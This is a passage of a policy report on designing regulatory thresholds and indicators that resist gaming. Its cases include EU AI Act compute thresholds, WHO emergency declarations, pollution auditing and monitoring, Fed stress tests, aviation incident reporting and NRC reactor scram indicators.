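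The European Commission's guidelines partly deal with distillation by counting the computation that went into the original model towards the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works well when one company makes both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much computation the competitor used. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation. California's law did not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final version covers the same models as California's.

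Modified models need a separate rule. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts typical fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) at less than 1 percent. Almost everyone who adapts a model is therefore exempt from these duties, including anyone who removes its safeguards with little computation.

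Computation during use is harder to include. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and computation during use. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of another's training computation and ten times its computation during use would get the same score. This score would track ability better. But users can decide how long a model works on each question, so the developer would not know the score before training, and knowing it in advance is the main advantage of measuring training computation alone.

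Discretion can cover some of the models that fall outside a compute threshold. The Commission may designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations. The developer of a model above the threshold may also try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

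### Which way to move the threshold

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The Act sets no formula or date for doing so. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, had reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

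People who agree that the figure is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Training methods keep improving, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. But developers also keep training larger models, so a threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced ones should rise. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Act supports both readings, since it mentions improvements in algorithms and also requires thresholds that "reflect the state of the art". The Commission would have to decide the threshold's purpose before choosing a number.

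Proposals for international agreements differ widely on where to set compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give figures would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Three of the four also require licensing or monitoring above a lower level, which in each case is a hundredth of the prohibited level. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would need a licence or monitoring under two of the four proposals and would be illegal under the other two.

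### How to detect people stopping just short

Economists call it bunching when unusually many cases fall just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose safety duties begin when a plant stores 100 tonnes of a toxic gas. An analyst counts plants in bands of 5 tonnes, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from 100 tonnes, and uses it to estimate how many plants would be near the threshold without the rule. If the estimates are 40 plants just below 100 tonnes and 38 just above, but the actual counts are 66 and 12, about 26 plants have probably moved from above the threshold to below it.

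This comparison shows that the threshold changed something, but not whether the change was good. The 26 plants might really store less gas, or they might have split their stock between two sites or reported a false figure. The analyst also has to check that no other rule begins at the same point and that people are not rounding their figures.

England's four-hour target for emergency departments produced a large spike in patients who left just before four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) used the rest of the distribution to estimate how long these patients would have stayed without the target. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes. Deaths among them fell by about 14 percent, and the researchers thought the shorter waits were the most likely reason. Doctors also admitted more of these patients to hospital, which could look like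 gaming because an admitted patient no longer counts as waiting. A regulator who saw only the spike might have concluded that hospitals were manipulating the figures.

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has deliberately kept a model just below a computing threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to get a highly capable model with less training computation than the threshold. A developer could also stop training the 100-billion-parameter model above at 16 trillion tokens, which would put it at 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations with little loss of ability. But developers might use these methods simply to save money, because training is expensive. Tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ operations soon, which suggests that the European duties are not a strong deterrent.

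The lack of evidence for bunching is only mildly reassuring, because bunching would be very hard to detect. If the smooth curve predicted 4 models just below a threshold, chance alone would produce 6 or more about one time in five. Chance would almost never produce 600 or more when the curve predicted 400, but there are far too few large AI models for a comparison of that size. Many developers also keep their figures secret, and an outsider's estimate can easily be wrong by more than the model's distance from the threshold.

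### The WHO's emergency declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on judgement instead of a numerical threshold. Its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern if an outbreak or other event is extraordinary, could spread between countries, and may need a coordinated response. Until recently this was the only formal alarm, with no intermediate level. The COVID-19 outbreak showed the drawback in January 2020. Jee (2020), a member of the WHO's Emergency Committee, reports in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that the committee met on 22 and 23 January and again on 30 January. The WHO declared an emergency only after the second meeting.

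The committee and the Director-General later criticised the all-or-nothing alarm, and some countries proposed adding a lower level, like the amber of a traffic light. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) argues against it. The WHO already publishes early information about outbreaks, and a 2021 review concluded that a formal intermediate alarm would not solve the main problem, which was that governments failed to act. Governments rejected the lower level and instead amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher one, the pandemic emergency, which has been in force since September 2025. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.

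Zhang and Guo expect the higher level to prompt more action. They cite the 2021 review, which found that most countries substantially increased their response only after the Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. That was almost six weeks after the formal emergency declaration, and the word "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations. The timing fits their argument, but the outbreak had also become much worse by March, and governments may have been reacting to that. A higher level also would not have shortened the delay in January 2020, because an event has to qualify as an ordinary emergency first.

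The WHO used the two-level system on 17 May 2026, when it declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports ten confirmed cases in the two countries and 246 suspected cases in the Congo. The Director-General acted two days before the Emergency Committee met and agreed. A rule requiring 100 confirmed cases would have delayed the declaration and given countries that fear trade and travel restrictions a reason to test fewer people. By 17 November the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The early declaration was not enough to stop the epidemic, though nobody can observe how large the epidemic would have been if the declaration had come later.

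The WHO also matched its advice to each country's risk, which gave supporters of a lower level some of what they wanted. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) assessed the risk as very high for the Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere. It advised neighbouring countries to investigate any suspected case within 24 hours, and asked distant ones mainly to prepare for sick travellers and inform the public.

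Who may declare an emergency is still contested. If the Director-General and the affected country cannot agree within 48 hours, the decision goes through the Emergency Committee, whose use of the criteria has often been criticized. *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes a separate declaration that the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, can make for the continent. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the 2024 amendments, most because their parliaments had not yet approved them. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a country that has not accepted that level.

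### What to put in writing

A designer can prevent many of these disputes by settling four questions before anyone comes near the threshold.

| Question | EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | WHO emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | The developer estimates its own computation | Countries report outbreaks, and the WHO can follow up other reports |
| Who declares? | The law presumes systemic risk; the developer may contest this, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold | The Director-General, after consulting the country and usually the Emergency Committee |
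| What follows? | Binding duties to assess and reduce risks, with fines | Recommendations that do not bind countries |
| Who may change it? | The Commission, by delegated act | The World Health Assembly, though a country may reject the change |

The answer to the last question should include the date of the next review and the evidence that would justify changing the threshold. Without these, any proposal to change it is likely to come from someone who has just crossed it or is about to. The first question needs the most care, because both systems get their initial figures from a company or country that may suffer for reporting them.

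## Getting truthful data from those who have reasons to hide it

A regulator may fine a factory that reports high emissions, and other governments may close their borders to a country that reports an outbreak. The factory and the country both have a reason to understate the problem, as German banks did when lower risk estimates reduced the capital they had to hold. A designer can make false reports harder to get away with by changing who takes the measurement and when, or make honest reports less risky by protecting the people who report bad news.

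### Who pays the measurer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chooses and pays a private auditor, as companies do in financial accounting. The state's High Court, which created the scheme in 1996, added safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper one for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

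Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
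- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old rules, which showed how false the usual reports were. These are the results for particles in boiler smoke:

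| Reading under the old rules | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the legal limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Their reported readings clustered below the limit, but the repeat readings did not, which ruled out the possibility that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply.

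The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

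Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because truthful data changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

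The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although other samples from those plants suggest that the readings were real. The experiment also tested the four changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the changes probably depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

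Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. The central fund used money raised for the study, so a regulator copying the scheme would need a permanent source, such as an equal levy on every plant. The same conflict of interest can arise when an AI company chooses and pays its outside evaluators.

### Checks that people can see coming

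Even an honest measurer can produce misleading data if people know when to expect the measurement. Hundreds of American air monitors collect particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates before the year begins. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites.

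Particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's average in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a 7 percent gap lasted all year, a county with an average of 15.5 on unmonitored days would record about 14.5 on monitored days and meet the limit.

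Few other causes of pollution follow a six-day cycle, so the comparison is convincing. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near monitors that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and barely changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back for a day at a time, without polluting more afterwards to make up for it.

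The satellite could not show who was cutting back. Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the cutbacks, because they follow the readings closely and face penalties if their county fails. On monitored days, cities were about 10 percent more likely to begin a public pollution warning asking people to drive less and save energy. That amounts to about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can explain only a small part of the gap.

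Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity for gaming. By the agency's older cost estimates, it would add about $20,000 a year per site, or $12 million for some 600 sites. The gap at sites monitored every third day was under 0.3 percent and could have been chance, so that schedule might achieve most of the benefit, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites. Random dates would also help, but they are harder to administer.

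Even a continuous monitor can be offline when pollution is high. A Resources Radio interview with Zou covered a rule that the US Acid Rain Program uses to prevent this. If a plant has too many missing readings, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest value from the recent past, so the plant has little reason to lose data deliberately.

### When to announce a check

An unpredictable check deters people only if they expect to lose more from it than from obeying. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) explains this with police who can watch only part of a road. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their location secret, similar drivers will either slow down along the whole road or speed along all of it.

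Suppose a plant has ten barriers, each costs 10 to maintain, and an inspector has time to check two. If the plant doesn't know which two, each barrier has a 20 percent chance of a check. The plant will maintain a barrier if:

fine for neglect × chance of a check > cost of upkeep

| Fine | Expected fine if the choice is secret | Barriers maintained if secret | Barriers maintained if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
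| 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Keeping the choice secret is better than announcing it when the fine is above 50, and worse when the fine is below 50. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Pupils who find learning easy will study the whole subject if they can't predict the questions, but those who find it very hard may give up unless they know what the exam will cover.

An inspector can also combine the two approaches. With a fine of 40, the inspector could name seven barriers and secretly choose two of them to check. Each then has a 29 percent chance of being checked and an expected fine of about 11.4, so the plant maintains all seven. This resembles a police crackdown, in which officers concentrate on one group or place for a while. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for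 police with limited resources, and found support for this in Belgian traffic data.

Maintaining seven of the ten barriers is better than maintaining two, but the plant would still neglect three, and one of those might be the barrier needed to prevent a catastrophe. For catastrophic risks, it is therefore worth paying for enough inspectors, or setting a high enough fine, to make secret checks of all ten effective. Fines alone may not be enough, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Inspectors also rarely know what upkeep costs, so a scheme of secret checks needs a margin for error.

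### Secret, random and later-chosen measures

A designer can hide the measure itself as well as the time and place of a check. Manheim discusses keeping the measure secret, deciding part of it by chance, and choosing it after people have done the work.

Secrecy works best when people understand the goal without knowing the measure, as pupils know the subject of an exam but not the questions. It tends to wear off because people can work out the measure from who gets rewarded, so it suits a measure the designer uses once and then replaces. Random weights reduce the benefit of concentrating on one component, but two people who did the same work can get different rewards. Choosing the measure later lets an evaluator ignore a component that people have gamed, but it also lets a dishonest evaluator pick whichever measure favours a friend or justifies a decision already made. Manheim suggests letting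 the evaluator only drop or reweight components from a list fixed in advance, and giving the choice to an uninvolved third party.

All of these methods can seem unfair and make it harder for people to learn. Managers who don't know why their plant scored badly cannot easily improve it, and if they find out only at the end of the year, they have had no chance to fix the problem during the year. Secrecy also conflicts with the legal principle that people should be able to know a rule before anyone punishes them for breaking it.

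A regulator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing everything it requires and hiding only which items it will check. The plant in the example would know that it must maintain all ten barriers, and to what standard, but not which two the inspector will check. The inspector would explain the results afterwards. To prevent favouritism, the regulator could choose the two barriers by lot and leave a sealed copy of the draw with someone else before the visit.

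### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

A regulator cannot easily publish a requirement while hiding how it checks compliance when the same calculation does both. Every year, the US Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the result helps to set how much capital each bank must hold. For years it published the scenario and the results but withheld important details of its models.

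Banks objected that they could not plan for a requirement that changed for reasons they could not see. Industry groups sued in December 2024, complaining that opaque models had produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed that the tests lacked transparency and a meaningful way to appeal, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes in the models.

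The main objection is that banks could use the details to reduce their requirements without reducing their risk. Suppose the model predicts losses of 6 percent on one kind of loan and 4 percent on another, although the two are equally risky. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second reduces its predicted loss by $200 million without becoming any safer. If many banks do the same, they will all hold the loans whose risk the model underestimates. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, also worried that banks might copy a published model instead of building their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank overlooks the same danger.

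The side that favoured disclosure has largely won. A Federal Reserve staff memo (2025) proposed publishing the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations of its stress test models, and inviting comments on the scenarios every year. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep the existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September, by a vote of 6–1 according to the journalist Kyle Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026).

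The rules include some protection against gaming. Banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and only the more damaging one will count. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two results, and it expects the whole set of changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do that if the results varied independently from year to year. But averaging also means a real increase in a bank's risk will have only half its effect on the requirement in the first year.

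TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* reports that Michael Barr, who cast the vote against the changes to the Federal Reserve's stress test, said they would significantly weaken it and worried that it would no longer be credible. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants to stop using the test to set capital. According to Bao's news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, he would use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

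The advantage of Appel's proposal is that a bank would know its capital requirement in advance but not which dangers supervisors planned to examine. The proposal would need some other rule for setting capital, though, and banks could game that too. Under the rules as adopted, the best early evidence of gaming would be banks moving into the loans for which the published model predicts unusually low losses. Supervisors could look for this from the first year, but only a recession would show how far the model had underestimated losses.

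### What a rise in reported incidents means

When a pilot mishears an instruction or a nurse nearly gives the wrong drug, often nobody else knows. A designer who wants this information has to rely on people to report their own mistakes, so the number of reports depends on their honesty as well as on the level of danger.

| Situation | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 20 |
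| More danger | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| More honesty | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Less danger and more honesty | 80 | 50% | 40 |

When the number of reports doubles, a manager cannot tell which of the last three rows applies. The rise in reported leaks at the Texas City refinery was ambiguous in the same way.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the psychologist Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had more errors on record. An observer who had not seen the error figures found that staff in some units discussed mistakes openly, while staff in others feared blame. Eight units is a very small sample, but a later study of English hospitals by Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) also found more reports where staff surveys suggested a better safety culture. It found no relation between reporting rates and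 death rates.

A second source of data can separate danger from honesty. Suppose that pilots report 40 altitude errors in a year, radar independently detects 50, and 20 errors appear on both lists. Pilots reported 20 of the 50 errors that radar caught, or 40 percent, so their 40 reports suggest a total of about 100. In general, the estimated total is:

pilots' reports × radar detections ÷ errors on both lists

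If pilots report 60 errors the next year, radar again detects 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimate is still 100. Reports rose by half because pilots became more willing to report. This method assumes that pilots are equally likely to report an error whether or not radar caught it. If they mainly report errors they think someone else has noticed, the estimated total will be too low.

Rewarding people for having few reports encourages them to hide incidents, while rewarding them for having many encourages them to report trivial ones. It is usually better to reward managers for how they respond to reports, such as how quickly they fix the faults that staff describe.

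### How American aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to pass the warning to other airlines.

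The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for most of the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone for details. They remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of the report, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If they find an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it.

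The FAA does not use safety reports made to NASA to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the reporting system does not cover. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and must not show that the person is unqualified, and the FAA must not have found another violation by that person in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record. These conditions protect people who make honest mistakes without letting others break rules deliberately and escape the penalty by reporting themselves.

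These protections also affect which mistakes people report. The waiver is most valuable to a pilot who thinks the FAA may already know, so the database probably contains too many errors that radar can detect and too few that nobody else noticed. NASA does not verify most accounts, and removing the names makes it hard for later researchers to question the people who wrote them. NASA warns that the number of reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, so the system is a poor source of indicators, though it is a good way to discover hazards.

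There is strong evidence that people trust NASA's aviation safety reporting system. It has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The evidence from Denmark is clearer because it allows a before-and-after comparison. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports confidential and protected the people who made them from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 the year after. Most of that increase almost certainly came from controllers reporting incidents they would previously have kept to themselves.

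It is much harder to show that such reports prevent crashes. American airlines became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and warning equipment also improved. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, found that American airlines from 1990 to 2007 became safer after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses whose danger was less obvious. Someone therefore has to read the reports and explain why an event that ended well could have ended badly.

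### Outbreaks and travel bans

Protecting those who report is harder when the punishment comes from third parties. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but the WHO cannot stop other governments from closing their borders. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The affected country then suffers most of the harm from any travel or trade restrictions, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit of the warning.

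South African scientists announced a worrying new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 25 November 2021. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours within hours, and the United States soon restricted travel from eight countries in the region. The WHO named the variant Omicron the next day. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before the announcement. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The United States lifted its restrictions at the end of December, by which time Omicron was already spreading widely there.

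Imposing a ban can be reasonable, since even a short delay can give hospitals time to prepare. But each government considers mainly its own protection, and none bears the harm if other countries hide future outbreaks.

Concealment is difficult to study because successful cases leave no record. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) addressed this problem by tracking how many African countries reported meningitis to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. After a 1987 outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported cases. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and some countries that had not reported before began to do so. Changes in the disease could account for part of this pattern, but both times reporting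 moved in the direction one would expect from the incentives.

A government that cares only about its costs will report an outbreak if:

cost of restrictions − value of help < cost of a slower response + chance of discovery × cost of discovery

Suppose a government that reports an outbreak would face restrictions costing 100 and receive help worth 20, so reporting costs 80. Concealment costs 30 because the outbreak grows, and another 150 if other countries find out. The government will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is more than one in three. Doubling the help lowers that threshold to one in five. If help stayed at 20 but other countries halved the restrictions for prompt reporting, reporting would cost 30, and the government would gain nothing from concealment even if it were certain to avoid discovery.

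Outsiders can also raise the chance of discovery. The WHO may act on unofficial information, such as news stories or doctors' messages, and ask a government to confirm it. Testing arriving travellers and the waste water from aircraft can reveal an outbreak that a government has not announced. These methods also help when local officials have hidden the outbreak from the national government.

The amended health regulations add a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries and a requirement that the WHO help countries obtain vaccines, medicines and tests. But they don't compensate a country for the restrictions others impose after it reports an outbreak. A government whose restrictions go beyond the WHO's advice must still explain its reasons, but it faces no penalty if those reasons are poor.

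The World Health Assembly adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, which links the sharing of dangerous pathogens to the sharing of vaccines. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce available to the WHO, at least half of it free. The Assembly left the detailed rules to an annex, which countries must adopt before the agreement can open for signature. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

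This promise has two weaknesses as an incentive to report. The WHO would distribute the products according to need, so a country that reported early would have no special claim to them. The products would also arrive only if the outbreak became a pandemic emergency, whereas South Africa lost its flights within hours. A fund that paid countries soon after they reported an outbreak would get help to them much closer to the time of the loss.

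Such a fund would be difficult to design. The World Bank created a pandemic insurance scheme in 2017 that paid for Ebola only if the disease also killed at least 20 people in a second country. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people there but very few elsewhere, so the insurance paid nothing. But if the fund paid for every notification, governments could collect money for minor outbreaks. It could limit this by paying a small amount immediately and the rest after independent laboratories had confirmed the disease.

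## Testing, revising and retiring an indicator

An indicator can become less useful even when its data are reported truthfully, because people find new ways to respond to it, equipment changes, and danger can build up in something it does not count. The designer then has to notice the decline and correct it without making matters worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has argued with the industry about one such indicator since the 1980s.

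### Counting emergency shutdowns

A scram is a sudden reactor shutdown, started by an automatic system or an operator. An unplanned scram means that something went wrong, so a plant with many of them may be badly run. But a scram is also the right response when that happens. A plant can reduce its count by repairing faulty equipment, or by having its operators wait a little longer to see whether a problem clears up.

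The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, warned the NRC about this in July 1985. Its president, Zack Pate, wrote that "we cannot afford to have any operator feel concern over initiating a scram" that seemed warranted. He raised the concern again in a September 1989 letter, which Taylor (1989) passed on to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. Pate had found automatic scrams mentioned in 37 of 61 recent NRC plant assessments. He compared this to an aviation regulator pressing pilots to fly, and asked the NRC to stop tracking and publishing manual scrams.

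The NRC (1989) replied that it already left manual scrams out of its formal indicators, so that operators would not hesitate to shut a reactor down by hand, but it refused to ignore them altogether. If only automatic scrams counted, operators could improve the figure by shutting the reactor down just before the automatic system did, although the NRC had seen only one possible instance of this. Reviewing manual scrams can also reveal serious faults. On 25 February 1983, operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey shut down a reactor by hand, and investigators found that the automatic system had failed. It had also failed three days earlier, but a manual scram hid the fault and nobody reviewed that event carefully enough to find it.

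In April 2000 the NRC introduced a new system of oversight, with an indicator that counted both kinds of scram:

unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran in those quarters

A reactor that runs 80 percent of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year. A result above 3 can bring extra oversight, and there are further thresholds at 6 and 25. Less than three weeks before the start, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out. The request caused some surprise, according to the votes recorded in NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000). One commissioner had raised the question a year earlier, and neither NEI nor the many plant managers he spoke to had been worried. All five commissioners kept manual scrams in for the time being and told staff to review the request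 through the formal procedure for changing indicators.

The industry proposed a replacement indicator that avoided the word "scram" and counted any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) announced a six-month trial at 21 reactors and published five criteria for judging it before the first data arrived. During the trial, the NRC kept judging the reactors on the old indicator.

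The NRC (2002) reported that the old and new versions of the indicator recorded the same eight scrams. But when staff reviewed the 92 scrams from 2000, they found 13 that the new version would probably have missed. Clearer wording would have captured six of these, but nobody could find simple wording for the other seven. The new version also still counted manual shutdowns, so it would not have reassured a hesitant operator, and the NRC kept the old one.

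The trial was more useful for a second indicator, the number of scrams in which a plant lost its normal means of removing heat. Past rates suggested that the trial reactors would have about 2.4 such events in six months. They reported none under the existing definition and two under a revised one, so the NRC adopted the revised definition. But plants kept asking what counted, and in 2007 the NRC replaced this indicator with "scrams with complications". According to the NRC (2007), a scram now counts as complicated if, for example, emergency systems lose power or the normal cooling water is unavailable. Two complicated scrams within 12 months lead to more oversight. The NRC also continues to count all scrams.

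NEI now wants to abolish the newer indicator, a change the NRC would have to approve. Riti (2026) sets out the industry's case in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, arguing that the indicator only relabels scrams that the total already includes, that its threshold has no basis in calculated risk, and that its definition does not suit newer reactor designs. Plants had submitted eight requests for clarification across all the indicators since 2022, and four of them were about this one.

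A separate count of scrams with complications adds some information, since two plants with two scrams each have the same total even if one of them lost emergency power both times. Inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway, so the NRC would probably learn of the difference without the separate count. But it would lose a fixed rule that two complicated scrams in a year lead to more oversight, whoever is in charge at the time.

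### Whether operators ever hesitated

Operators have sometimes been slow to scram a reactor, but the sources reviewed here document no case of an operator delaying to keep the scram count low. Pate wrote in 1989 that operators had been slow in several events since early 1988, but conceded that he could not directly attribute the delays to pressure from the NRC. The NRC replied that it knew of no unsafe action that its indicators had caused. Years later, in *NRC Inspection Report 05000298/2005012*, Walker asked the Cooper plant in Nebraska how it trained operators to scram a reactor manually, and whether their actions after an event in July 2003 met its current standards. Neither question connects the operators' actions to the indicator.

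The lack of a documented case is weak evidence, because an operator who waited 20 seconds would be unlikely to record the reason, and if the problem then went away, there would be no scram to investigate. Hesitation should still make automatic scrams more common, because the automatic system would act first more often. Figures in *Fiscal Year 2007 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* give an average of 0.56 automatic scrams per plant in 1998 and 1999, and 0.51 from 2001 to 2007, when the indicator also counted manual scrams. Better equipment could have hidden a small effect.

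Most operators also had little reason to hesitate. There were 92 scrams in 2000 at roughly 100 reactors, so a typical plant was far below the threshold of 3. A better search would compare how quickly operators at plants one scram short of the threshold acted in real events and in the training simulator, where a scram has no consequences.

### Four tests for decay

One test is to compare the indicator with a measure that carries no reward or penalty, as researchers did when they compared German banks' risk estimates with the interest rates they charged. If the two used to move together and now do not, the indicator has probably decayed. The comparison needs many sites, because with only 20 the correlation could appear to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 by chance about 5% of the time. With 100 sites, that would almost never happen.

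Measures without any stakes are also hard to find. The NRC watches industry-wide trends for signs of trouble, but it also reports the number of adverse trends to Congress as a measure of its own performance, according to its *Fiscal Year 2007 Results of the Industry Trends Program*. When catastrophes are too rare to check an indicator against, the measure used for comparison is also a proxy, so the two can agree perfectly and both miss the sequence of events that leads to disaster.

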